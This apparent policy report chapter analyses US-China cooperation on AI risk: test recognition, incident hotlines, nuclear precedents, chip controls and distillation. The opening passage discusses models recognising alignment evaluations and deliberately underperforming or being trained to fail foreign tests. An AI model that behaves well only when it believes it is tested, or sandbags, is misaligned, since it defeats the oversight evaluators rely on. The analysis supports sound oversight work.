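Joint evaluation assumes that a model behaves in a test roughly as it will in use. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, though it does not prove that the model was hiding anything, since a model can consider that possibility without behaving better because of it.

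Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise the test. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that a good test would catch such a model 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 2%. Now suppose a misaligned model recognises the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. The test then catches it only 3.2% of the time (80% of the remaining 4%), and after a pass the chance of misalignment is still 9.7%. Fifty different tests would catch the model about 80% of the time if its failures to recognise them were independent, but a model that is good at recognising one test is probably good at recognising others.

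A model's knowledge that it is being tested is a smaller problem when testing for dangerous capabilities than for alignment. If a model breaks into a test network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it knew about the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have used it badly, or it may have held back on purpose. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests the developer expects a foreign government to use. A joint test is therefore better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out, which limits its use to a government that wants to reassure its public.

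UK AISI recommends making the tasks more realistic and recording the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Testers can also retrain a copy of the model to do its best on the test, or examine the calculations inside it for signs that it has recognised the test. Both of these methods generally require access to the weights, which a developer would be least willing to give a rival. So as models get better at recognising tests, convincing tests have to be more intrusive, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

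*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) treats testing before release as one of three kinds of oversight, along with monitoring a system in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Evidence from actual use becomes more valuable as tests become easier for models to recognise. But the American government can't monitor a closed Chinese model in use inside a Chinese company, and Beijing is in the same position with American models. Either government might not learn of an incident in the other's country until someone reported it.

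## Hotlines and incident notification

Hotlines and accident-reporting agreements are meant to let a government learn of an incident in a rival country early and ask about it, even if the two governments distrust each other. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. Earlier channels suggest that the equipment matters less than whether anyone answers and what information the two sides have agreed to send.

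### Four arrangements and the emergencies they suit

People use "hotline" to mean several things. A leaders' hotline connects two heads of government, who can order their forces to hold back but will rarely understand a technical fault. A military link connects defence ministries or commanders. A technical contact point is an office staffed at all hours by specialists who can exchange network addresses, file signatures and software fixes. A duty to notify is a promise to report certain events whether or not the other side asks, which a government can fulfil through any of these channels.

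| Event | Who should talk first | What the message should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of a civilian AI system | Technical contact points | How to recognise the system, block it and shut down copies |
| Loss of control of a military AI system | Military commanders | Where it is, and that nobody ordered what it is doing |
| Autonomous cyberattack of unclear origin | Technical contact points, with leaders ready to join | Records showing who or what gave the orders |
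| Stolen model | Technical contact points | File signatures that help data centres find copies |
| Dangerous discovery | A few named officials | What needs protection, but not the method of attack |

A duty to notify matters most for a stolen model or a dangerous discovery, because the other country may see no sign of either until somebody uses it. But the government that knows has reasons to keep quiet, since a theft is embarrassing and a warning about a discovery may reveal part of it.

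Christian Ruhl, who studies global catastrophic risks at the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, argued for an AI hotline in Lawfare. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and American officers want to tell the Chinese military that anything it does is unintended. In another, China learns that a leading AI system in a third country has begun accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to act together. A military hotline would work in the first case but probably not in the second, where the people who understand the problem work at a company.

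Any duty to notify also needs a threshold. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the September agreement, cites a count by the British organisation CLTR of 1,664 incidents of AI systems going out of control by August, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. If each government reported all of these, officials might miss a serious one.

### What Washington and Moscow built

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters to President Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. The link was a pair of teleprinter connections rather than a telephone line. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate carefully and avoided the misunderstandings that a hurried conversation could cause.

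Leaders first used the link in a serious crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. Israel said the attack was a mistake. President Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier towards the ship and used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate, so that Moscow would not think the United States was entering the war. Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer.

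The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents added a duty for each government to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The government whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. Both governments had to report events they could not explain, namely unidentified objects on their missile warning systems and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI agreement could copy this by requiring a government that finds an unfamiliar AI agent in its networks to ask the other government about it before assuming hostile intent.

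In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow the next year. Their staff mostly send routine messages, such as notices of missile tests and of weapons moved or destroyed under treaties. New START alone produced more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Routine traffic keeps the equipment working and the staff trained. It also shows each side what normal activity looks like, which makes abnormal activity easier to notice.

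In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to notify each other of cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The message got through, but Moscow denied involvement, and the arrangement gave neither side a way to settle who was responsible.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

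The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive contamination on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident only that evening. Poland, which had detected the fallout with its own instruments, began giving out iodine on 29 April to protect people's thyroid glands. Iodine works best just before exposure or soon after it, so Poland lost useful time because of the Soviet silence.

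Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, and it came into force a month later. A country must notify others "forthwith" of an accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another state. The notice must give the time, exact place and nature of the accident, followed by further details such as its cause and the weather. Each member names an office that other governments can contact at any hour. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

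The convention sets no numerical threshold for reporting and no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no country notified the others of an accident. The stations still allowed other governments to learn of the release independently.

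Such a convention would be harder to enforce for AI. Anyone with a detector can pick up radiation from a nuclear accident, so a government has a reason to report one before its neighbours find out. A stolen model emits nothing to detect, but a runaway agent leaves traces in the networks it enters, so a duty to report loss of control would be somewhat easier to check than a duty to report theft.

### Calls that Beijing didn't answer

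The United States and China have had direct links for almost three decades. According to War on the Rocks, a secure telephone line between the presidents was announced in April 1998, three months after the two countries agreed to consult on safety at sea, and in February 2008 they agreed to connect their defence ministries.

China has often declined to use such contacts in a crisis. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying the United States had not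 created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

One Chinese objection to crisis channels is that they make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast. Chinese officials would rather stop the surveillance flights than help manage collisions, and some compare a hotline to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. Beijing also treats military talks as dependent on good relations, so cutting them off is a way to show anger. Finally, a Chinese officer who answers the phone before the party leadership has agreed on a position may have nothing he is allowed to say.

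Direct contacts have sometimes worked. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Milley told him that the United States was not going to attack, and called again in January 2021 after the riot at the Capitol. The calls addressed the kind of misreading that a rival's AI breakthrough could also cause.

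Christian Ruhl's *Call me, maybe?* (2023) reviews hotlines as a protection against global catastrophes. The evidence on hotlines is mostly a small number of case histories, and nobody can know whether the US and Soviet fleets would have clashed in June 1967 without the teleprinter hotline. This evidence supports the modest claim that a hotline can correct a misreading when both governments want to avoid war and will answer, but it gives little reason to think that installing one makes a reluctant government talk.

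The seat-belt objection has less force against an AI channel, at least for civilian accidents. An American company could lose control of an agent without the United States operating near China's coast, and China might be the victim. China could ask for a warning without conceding any right to the activity that caused the accident.

### A cyberattack that may be an accident

Suppose AI agents run by an American company damage the control systems of several Chinese ports. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to the company's data centre. They can't tell whether Washington ordered the attack or the agents went wrong while doing something else, so Beijing starts with a 50% chance that it was deliberate. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

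Washington calls to say that it was an accident. An innocent government would send that message 95% of the time, and a guilty one 90% of the time, since it has almost as much reason to deny responsibility. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the attack was deliberate becomes

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49%.

The hotline has worked perfectly, but Beijing has learned almost nothing. Now suppose Washington also supplies logs, records of the agents' instructions and actions that Chinese investigators can check. Such logs would be available in 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, because it is hard to fabricate a history that matches the damage. If Beijing received them, the chance that the incident was a deliberate attack would fall to about 11%.

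| What Beijing receives | How often after an accident | How often after a deliberate attack | Chance that the attack was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 95% | 90% | 49% |
| Checkable logs | 80% | 10% | 11% |
| No checkable logs, despite an agreement to supply them | 20% | 90% | 82% |

The last row shows a risk for an honest government, because the logs are missing or damaged in one accident out of five, and Washington then looks guilty. But missing logs are informative only if companies normally keep them. Without an agreement, checkable logs might exist in 20% of accidents and 5% of deliberate attacks. Their absence would then raise Beijing's estimate that the incident was deliberate from 50% to only 54%, and Beijing would have to decide whether to retaliate with little more information than it had before.

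Hashes can make logs checkable, as they can model weights in a joint test. Every hour the company deposits a hash of its agents' records with an institution in a third country. After the attack, it hands over the records for the relevant hours. Chinese investigators check them against the hashes, then compare the logged commands with the traces on the ports' own machines. If the company hashes its records in small pieces, it can reveal the part that concerns the ports without exposing other customers' data.

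The method proves only that the records are unchanged. A government planning an attack could enter a false instruction, perhaps telling the agents to test an American warehouse's security, and arrange for them to stray into the ports as if by accident. It would have to prepare this story before the attack and make every later command fit it, so the example allows for only a few successful forgeries.

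The channel needs evidence that both sides can check, and they have to agree on that evidence before an attack, because the hours afterward leave too little time to work it out. Someone also has to decide in advance which companies keep logs, for how long and in what format, and who may send them abroad despite privacy law and trade secrets.

### The channel agreed in 2026

In November 2025 the American and Chinese defence ministers agreed to set up military channels to prevent incidents from escalating, though neither government had begun that year's discussions of crisis communication with AI in mind. Domestic reporting rules also matter for a hotline, because a government can't warn its rival about an accident that a company has hidden from it. A law that California passed in September 2025 gave developers of frontier models 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or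 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The 15-day limit would be far too slow for a runaway agent. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 gave operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report serious cybersecurity incidents.

By May 2026 officials in Washington were discussing an emergency AI channel. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes this to alarm in Washington and Beijing over Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, and describes it as a surprising reversal for an administration that had shown little interest in such talks. Mythos was an American breakthrough, but the discussions it prompted are the kind of response the shared-hazard framing recommends for a foreign one.

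Huxiu points to another possible cause. It retells a CNN report that in the spring, during the war with Iran, American military analysts used an AI chatbot to process intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before American and Chinese officials met in New York to discuss the channel. Huxiu treats the ship as the direct cause, but the discussions in May came first, so it can't be the whole explanation. The episode shows that an AI incident need not involve a runaway system or an attack. Quickly asking Beijing about the ship's cargo might have helped, though American officers would have been reluctant to reveal their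 plan.

At the New York meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. This probably made agreement easier, since neither government had to settle the competition first.

On 26 September, the United States and China promised to set up a "bilateral communication channel". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, whose wording was almost identical, except that Washington wrote "SI incidents" where Beijing wrote "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two militaries were to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

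Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Huxiu, the main disagreement was over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. China insists on reciprocity and doesn't want Washington to set the threshold alone. This concern is reasonable because a definition written only by the United States might cover faults in open models, which Chinese companies publish, but leave out faults in American companies' closed models.

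*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reported that Bessent described the channel on 10 November as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent did not mention the channel in his account of the Shenzhen summit, in AsiaOne, but he said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use in cyberattacks. Those remarks might make Beijing wonder whether he would believe its explanation of an accident.

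Outside government, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* offers the most specific design, a dedicated channel for urgent cases such as a malfunctioning autonomous system, the theft of a frontier model's weights by non-state actors, or a compromised system attacking infrastructure in several countries. It argues that existing links are too slow and lack sufficient expertise, protocols and resilience. Resilience matters because an AI attack on telecommunications could disable the line that officials need to discuss it. Ruhl is open to building on existing links instead. That would be quicker, but it would leave AI incidents to military officers and embassy staff unless both governments added specialists.

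Some Chinese commentators also support a channel. China Daily (2026) quotes one, Teng, who wants emergency communication about AI-enabled attacks on critical systems and regular exchanges about criminal misuse. He calls such cooperation "responsible self-protection". This is close to the shared-hazard framing, and cooperation described this way may be easier to defend in Beijing than cooperation presented as a favour to Washington.

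Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the two leaders' support is not enough without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. The Treasury has led the American side, although the people who test models work at CAISI, in another department. Huxiu reported in September that China had not said which body would take the calls. Until both governments name an office, the best available test is a drill in which each side reports a simulated incident to the other at an inconvenient hour and times the reply.

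### Deception, and the capability that remains

A government can lie over a hotline. In 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer and private channel to Robert Kennedy, passed on assurances that Moscow was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba, when nuclear missiles were already on their way. A Chinese or American leader could likewise call a deliberate attack an accident, to escape blame and to gain time while the AI agents did more damage.

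Checkable logs reduce this danger but don't remove it. If an attacker could supply convincing false logs 40% of the time instead of 10%, Beijing would still face a 33% chance that the attack was deliberate after receiving them. Beijing should also protect itself without waiting for an answer. If it disconnects the ports and blocks the company's addresses right away, and delays only the decision to retaliate, an attacker gains much less by stalling. A warning could also be false, perhaps sent to make a rival shut down useful systems, so the recipient should look for signs of the danger in its own networks before taking a disruptive step.

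Critics can also object, correctly, that a hotline does nothing about the capability itself. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986, while the hotline between Washington and Moscow was in operation. A hotline could even make leaders feel safe enough to let companies hurry, much as seat belts are said to encourage drivers to take more risks.

Part of the harm from an AI accident depends on what people do after it starts. Retaliation for an attack that nobody ordered could do more damage than the attack itself. A prompt warning can also reduce the original harm. Prompt Soviet notice of Chernobyl, for example, would have helped Poland give out iodine sooner. If a company tells foreign network operators how to recognise its runaway agent, they can block it before it arrives.

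The objection is strongest for a stolen model. Once thieves have published the weights, a warning may give software companies a few days to fix the flaws the model is likely to find, but nobody can take the copies back.

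## Controls on the spread of dangerous capabilities

Nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, so governments also try to prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. Proliferation controls keep a capability from additional states, criminals and terrorists, and two rivals can both want such controls. Denial controls keep a capability, or the means to build it, from the rival, which gives the rival a strong reason to evade them.

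To tell safety controls from competitive ones, it helps to ask whether each government would welcome the other adopting the same measure. Washington and Beijing would each be glad if the other country's companies guarded their best models against ransomware gangs. But when China tightened its controls on rare earth exports in October 2025, Washington protested, although it had been restricting chip sales to China for three years.

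### What governments can control

| What to control | Who must cooperate | How the control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every company with a comparable model | Thieves copy the weights, or another company publishes its own |
| Chips | The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, and the companies that resell or rent chips | Smuggling, rental abroad, or production at home |
| Access to hosted models | Developers and everyone who resells access | False accounts, jailbreaks and distillation |
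| Research findings | Everyone who knows the finding or could make it | Leaks and independent rediscovery |

A company can protect its models' weights by limiting which staff can access them and by watching for large transfers out of its data centres. This protects the public only if every company with a comparable model does the same. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 shows the difficulty. It required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted open models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have reduced the number of models the rule covered. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

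Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. But chip controls mainly affect who can train a large model or run thousands of copies of it. A gang that wants to run one copy of an open model can rent the few chips it needs by the hour.

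Developers have the most control over models they host, because they can reverse their decisions about access. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It planned a broad release but at first limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Trusted access can give defenders time to use a model before attackers do. They need that time because OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had just warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). But if the trusted testers are all American or allied, people who defend Chinese hospitals can't use the model either.

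Research findings are the hardest to control because a finding may fit on one page, people can memorize it, and others can discover it independently.

### China's bomb and the 1968 treaty

Nuclear weapons offer the best record of rivals working together to limit the spread of a dangerous technology. The United States also considered asking the Soviet Union to help stop China from getting the bomb. China first tested one on 16 October 1964, but American officials had seen it coming for years. The declassified documents in Burr and Richelson (2001), *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, show that these officials discussed joint action with Moscow mainly before the test.

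In January 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman wrote to President Kennedy that cooperation with Moscow might "compel China to stop nuclear development". Harriman thought a shared fear of a nuclear-armed Germany could hold such a partnership together. That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defence secretary a study of ways to make China accept a test ban, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons plants. They preferred joint measures with the Soviet Union, but warned that no method was sure to work. In May the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised China over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin was not interested, partly because Washington was proposing a Multilateral Force that would share nuclear weapons with its European allies.

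Even after that refusal, President Johnson's advisers still saw possibilities for acting with Moscow in September 1964, though they opposed an unprovoked American attack. A document collection from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, does not make clear whether Secretary of State Dean Rusk ever seriously discussed the matter with Dobrynin.

A strike on China's nuclear plants might have removed India's main reason for building a bomb, but Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had already noted that the United States could not be sure of destroying everything and that China could rebuild. American intelligence was also poor. Burr and Richelson reproduce a diary in which the head of the Atomic Energy Commission recorded his surprise that the bomb used uranium-235, because analysts had expected plutonium. Planners who were wrong about the material could hardly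 be confident that they knew which plants to hit.

Officials also disagreed about how dangerous a nuclear China would be. Analysts at the State Department and the RAND Corporation expected it to be cautious, while one Pentagon office projected 100 million American deaths in a war with China in 1980, according to the National Security Archive. President Johnson and his advisers concluded that the United States could live with a nuclear China and that a confrontation just before the presidential election would be unwise, according to a summary of Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

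In 1962 the State Department had also begun an open and covert information campaign to limit public alarm about a Chinese nuclear test, especially in Asia. In September 1964 its spokesman said that American military plans already allowed for one. After the test, Johnson told his officials to stay calm. A government can stay calm more easily when it has expected the breakthrough, and American officials had not expected DeepSeek-R1.

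Four days after the test, Dobrynin asked Rusk what else the two countries could do to improve relations and suggested extending the 1963 test ban to every environment, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1964). Rusk replied that a wider ban needed adequate verification. Moscow was thus more willing to discuss general limits on testing than an operation against China.

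That November Johnson appointed a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, often called the Gilpatric Committee after its chairman, the former deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric. The State Department had been urging Johnson to arm allies such as West Germany and Japan with nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009). The committee was divided at first, but by January 1965 it agreed unanimously that the United States should try much harder to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even to friendly countries. It thought that an Indian or Japanese bomb, however useful against China, would probably lead Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to build their own, and then perhaps Germany.

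The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation expected the Soviet Union to share an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons because its neighbours might get them. It wanted a treaty against passing on or acquiring the weapons, backed by strong pressure on countries such as Germany, India and Israel. India could receive protection against nuclear attack, help with prestigious scientific projects and a larger role at the United Nations. The committee also thought other states would not forgo nuclear weapons forever while the superpowers continued their arms race, so it proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with cuts of perhaps 30%. It argued that the benefits of even partial success would outweigh the drawbacks.

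The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the White House kept the report from public discussion because Rusk had doubts about its recommendations. According to Time's *NUCLEAR PROLIFERATION*, the report was also kept secret because it warned that close cooperation with Moscow might seriously weaken the Western alliance. Johnson never formally issued the directive to carry out the recommendations. The report is therefore good evidence of how some officials came to see a common interest with Moscow, but weaker evidence of why policy changed.

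The United States gradually gave up on the Multilateral Force, which removed the Soviet Union's main objection to a treaty. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and countries began signing it in July 1968. States that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs but could not pass them on. Other members promised not to acquire any and accepted international inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

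This agreement was possible because both superpowers already had large arsenals and feared newcomers. The United States dropped a plan for its allies, but countries that gave up the option of a bomb, such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden, made the larger sacrifice. India refused to sign and called the treaty discriminatory. China, which joined in 1992, could keep its weapons because it counted as one of the permitted nuclear states.

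The most useful part of this history for AI is that Moscow refused a joint operation against one country but accepted a general rule. An American-Chinese rule on dangerous models would probably need to treat both as established powers and put most of the burden on others, including companies that build products on open models and countries too poor to train their own. These companies and countries would have good reason to ask what they would get in return.

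### India's test and the nuclear suppliers

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and called the test a peaceful explosion, so Canada and the United States had helped make the device possible without anyone clearly breaking the treaty.

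A country that insisted on strict inspections when exporting nuclear equipment could lose the sale to a country with looser conditions. France, a major exporter, had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan began meeting in London to agree on common conditions. The group, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, listed items that its members would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections and promised not to use the items for explosives. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. The group had 15 members when it published its guidelines in 1978.

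The suppliers were few enough to fit in one room, and they were selling large objects that inspectors could count. Moscow had a further reason to be strict, since it had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s and then quarrelled with China. The exporters' companies lost some sales, and France withdrew from a contract to build a plutonium plant in Pakistan. Importing countries were hurt more, because many of them had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology and now faced new limits that they had no part in writing.

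Pakistan built a nuclear bomb despite export controls. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked on uranium centrifuges for a Dutch contractor, took stolen designs home in the 1970s, and Pakistani agents bought many of the parts abroad. The controls made the bomb slower and more expensive to build, but the supplier countries could not take back the designs.

Frontier AI also has few suppliers, most of them American or Chinese. They could agree not to publish any model whose ability to help criminals exceeds a set limit, measured by the same tests on both sides. Competition gives them a reason to agree, as it did in London, because a Chinese company that kept its best model closed would want assurance that no American competitor would publish one instead. The agreement would be more fragile than the nuclear one because a single member could undo it by uploading a model.

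### American chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department said the chips could help China modernise its armed forces, including its weapons of mass destruction, and commit human rights abuses. A month earlier President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including chips. These statements describe denying capabilities to a rival. Some supporters add that a lead gives more time for work on safety, so the controls serve mixed purposes.

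US policy on AI chip sales to China changed direction several times in 2025. In April the Trump administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip built to comply with the earlier limits. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The Commerce Department adopted case-by-case review of these sales in January 2026. A November 2026 rule then tightened the controls by restricting Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

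In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in August it agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. The payment did not make the chip any safer, so it is hard to present chip controls as protection against catastrophe. The changes are easier to understand as bargaining over trade and relative power.

Smuggling has also weakened the controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the trade. Court cases give firmer but much smaller figures. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million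 worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, so controls can slow Chinese developers even when many chips get through.

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold back their country's development. They have also distrusted the chips that the controls still allow. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and the authorities then discouraged companies from buying it. American legislators have proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect, but Beijing could easily see such a feature as another backdoor.

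Still, chip controls may delay the spread of dangerous capabilities to third parties. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its leading models, and it expects to make major releases half as often if it loses its overseas computing power. If its next model is late, criminals who plan to download it also have to wait. This delay benefits people in both countries, but Beijing will not help enforce a policy that achieves it by weakening Chinese industry.

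A version of these controls that both governments could accept would focus on the customer. Companies that rent out chips in either country could check the identity of any customer who wants enough of them to train a frontier model, and refuse those who hide behind shell companies. This would make it harder for a private group to train a dangerous model unnoticed, but would do little to keep either government from building what it wanted.

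### Open weights and copied models

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish weights. Outside developers improve an open model and build products on it, and foreign customers who would never send data to China can run the model on their own machines. A ban on open release would remove these advantages, so Chinese companies would probably accept narrower limits more readily than a ban.

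Developers could remove a particular ability before publishing a model, as Moonshot did with some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. This works only if users can't easily put the ability back. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper by researchers from EleutherAI, UK AISI and elsewhere, tested filtering text about biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with about 7 billion parameters. The models resisted relearning the missing knowledge, even when trained on 300 million tokens of such text. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because a model that programs well has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

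The abilities of closed models can also spread through distillation, in which other companies train their own models on the closed models' answers. DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how well distillation can work. The team used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems, to train smaller models to imitate R1. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning instead scored 47%. Distillation also took much less computing power, because the large model had already found good solutions.

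In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, but it is also the only company that can see the accounts. Developers can respond by checking customers' identities, looking for coordinated patterns of questions and showing only a summary of the model's reasoning. These measures are less effective when resellers don't check their customers.

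Efforts to stop distillation, in which a company trains a model on another model's answers, are partly proliferation controls, since the company may leave out the original's safeguards and then publish the copy. But these efforts now mainly target Chinese competitors, and they help preserve an American lead. Beijing would have more reason to cooperate on a joint rule that also covered companies that distil Chinese models. Such a rule could require anyone who distils a model to test the copy for dangerous abilities before publishing it. That would deal with the hazard and leave the dispute about intellectual property to the courts.

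### How long a control lasts

A control on a capability loses value as the capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. If the cost falls by a constant factor each year, the time it takes is

years = ln(starting cost ÷ target cost) ÷ ln(yearly factor).

If costs fall by a factor of three each year, a $100 million project costs $1 million after ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years. Better methods and cheaper computing both contribute to the actual decline. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study by the AI research group Epoch AI, found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years.

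| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods, slow end of the range | 1.8 times | 7.8 years |
| Better methods, central estimate | 2.8 times | 4.4 years |
| Central estimate plus cheaper chips | 3.7 times | 3.5 years |
| Better methods, fast end of the range | 5.3 times | 2.8 years |

Three and a half years is therefore a reasonable but uncertain central estimate. Epoch AI's data on methods covers models from 2012 to 2023 and measures how well they predict text, while much recent progress has come from training models to reason and use tools. Costs may now be falling faster because AI does some of the research. But the calculation leaves out the costs of skilled staff and failed experiments, which may not fall at the same rate.

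These estimates also assume that the newcomer must train a model from scratch. If a company publishes a comparable model first, anyone can download it, and leading open models are only about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A capability spreads by whichever route is quickest. Suppose open release will take 7 months, distillation 12 months and independent training 42 months. Even perfect security against theft would not stop the capability from spreading in seven months. An agreement that delayed open release to 24 months would delay the spread by five months, because distillation would then be quickest. Blocking distillation as well would add another year.

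The case for including China in any serious attempt to limit proliferation is strong. American companies can guard their weights and block suspicious accounts on their own, but they can't decide when a Chinese company publishes. Likewise, keeping a Chinese model closed protects nobody if an American company releases a comparable one.

Nuclear suppliers had more time. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation expected power programmes to eventually put bomb material within reach of every industrial country, but enriching uranium or extracting plutonium still takes large plants and years of work. Governments could base a policy on that delay and keep it for decades. With AI, they have to decide quickly how to use the time they gain, for example to repair software or develop vaccines.

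### The cryptography findings of late 2026

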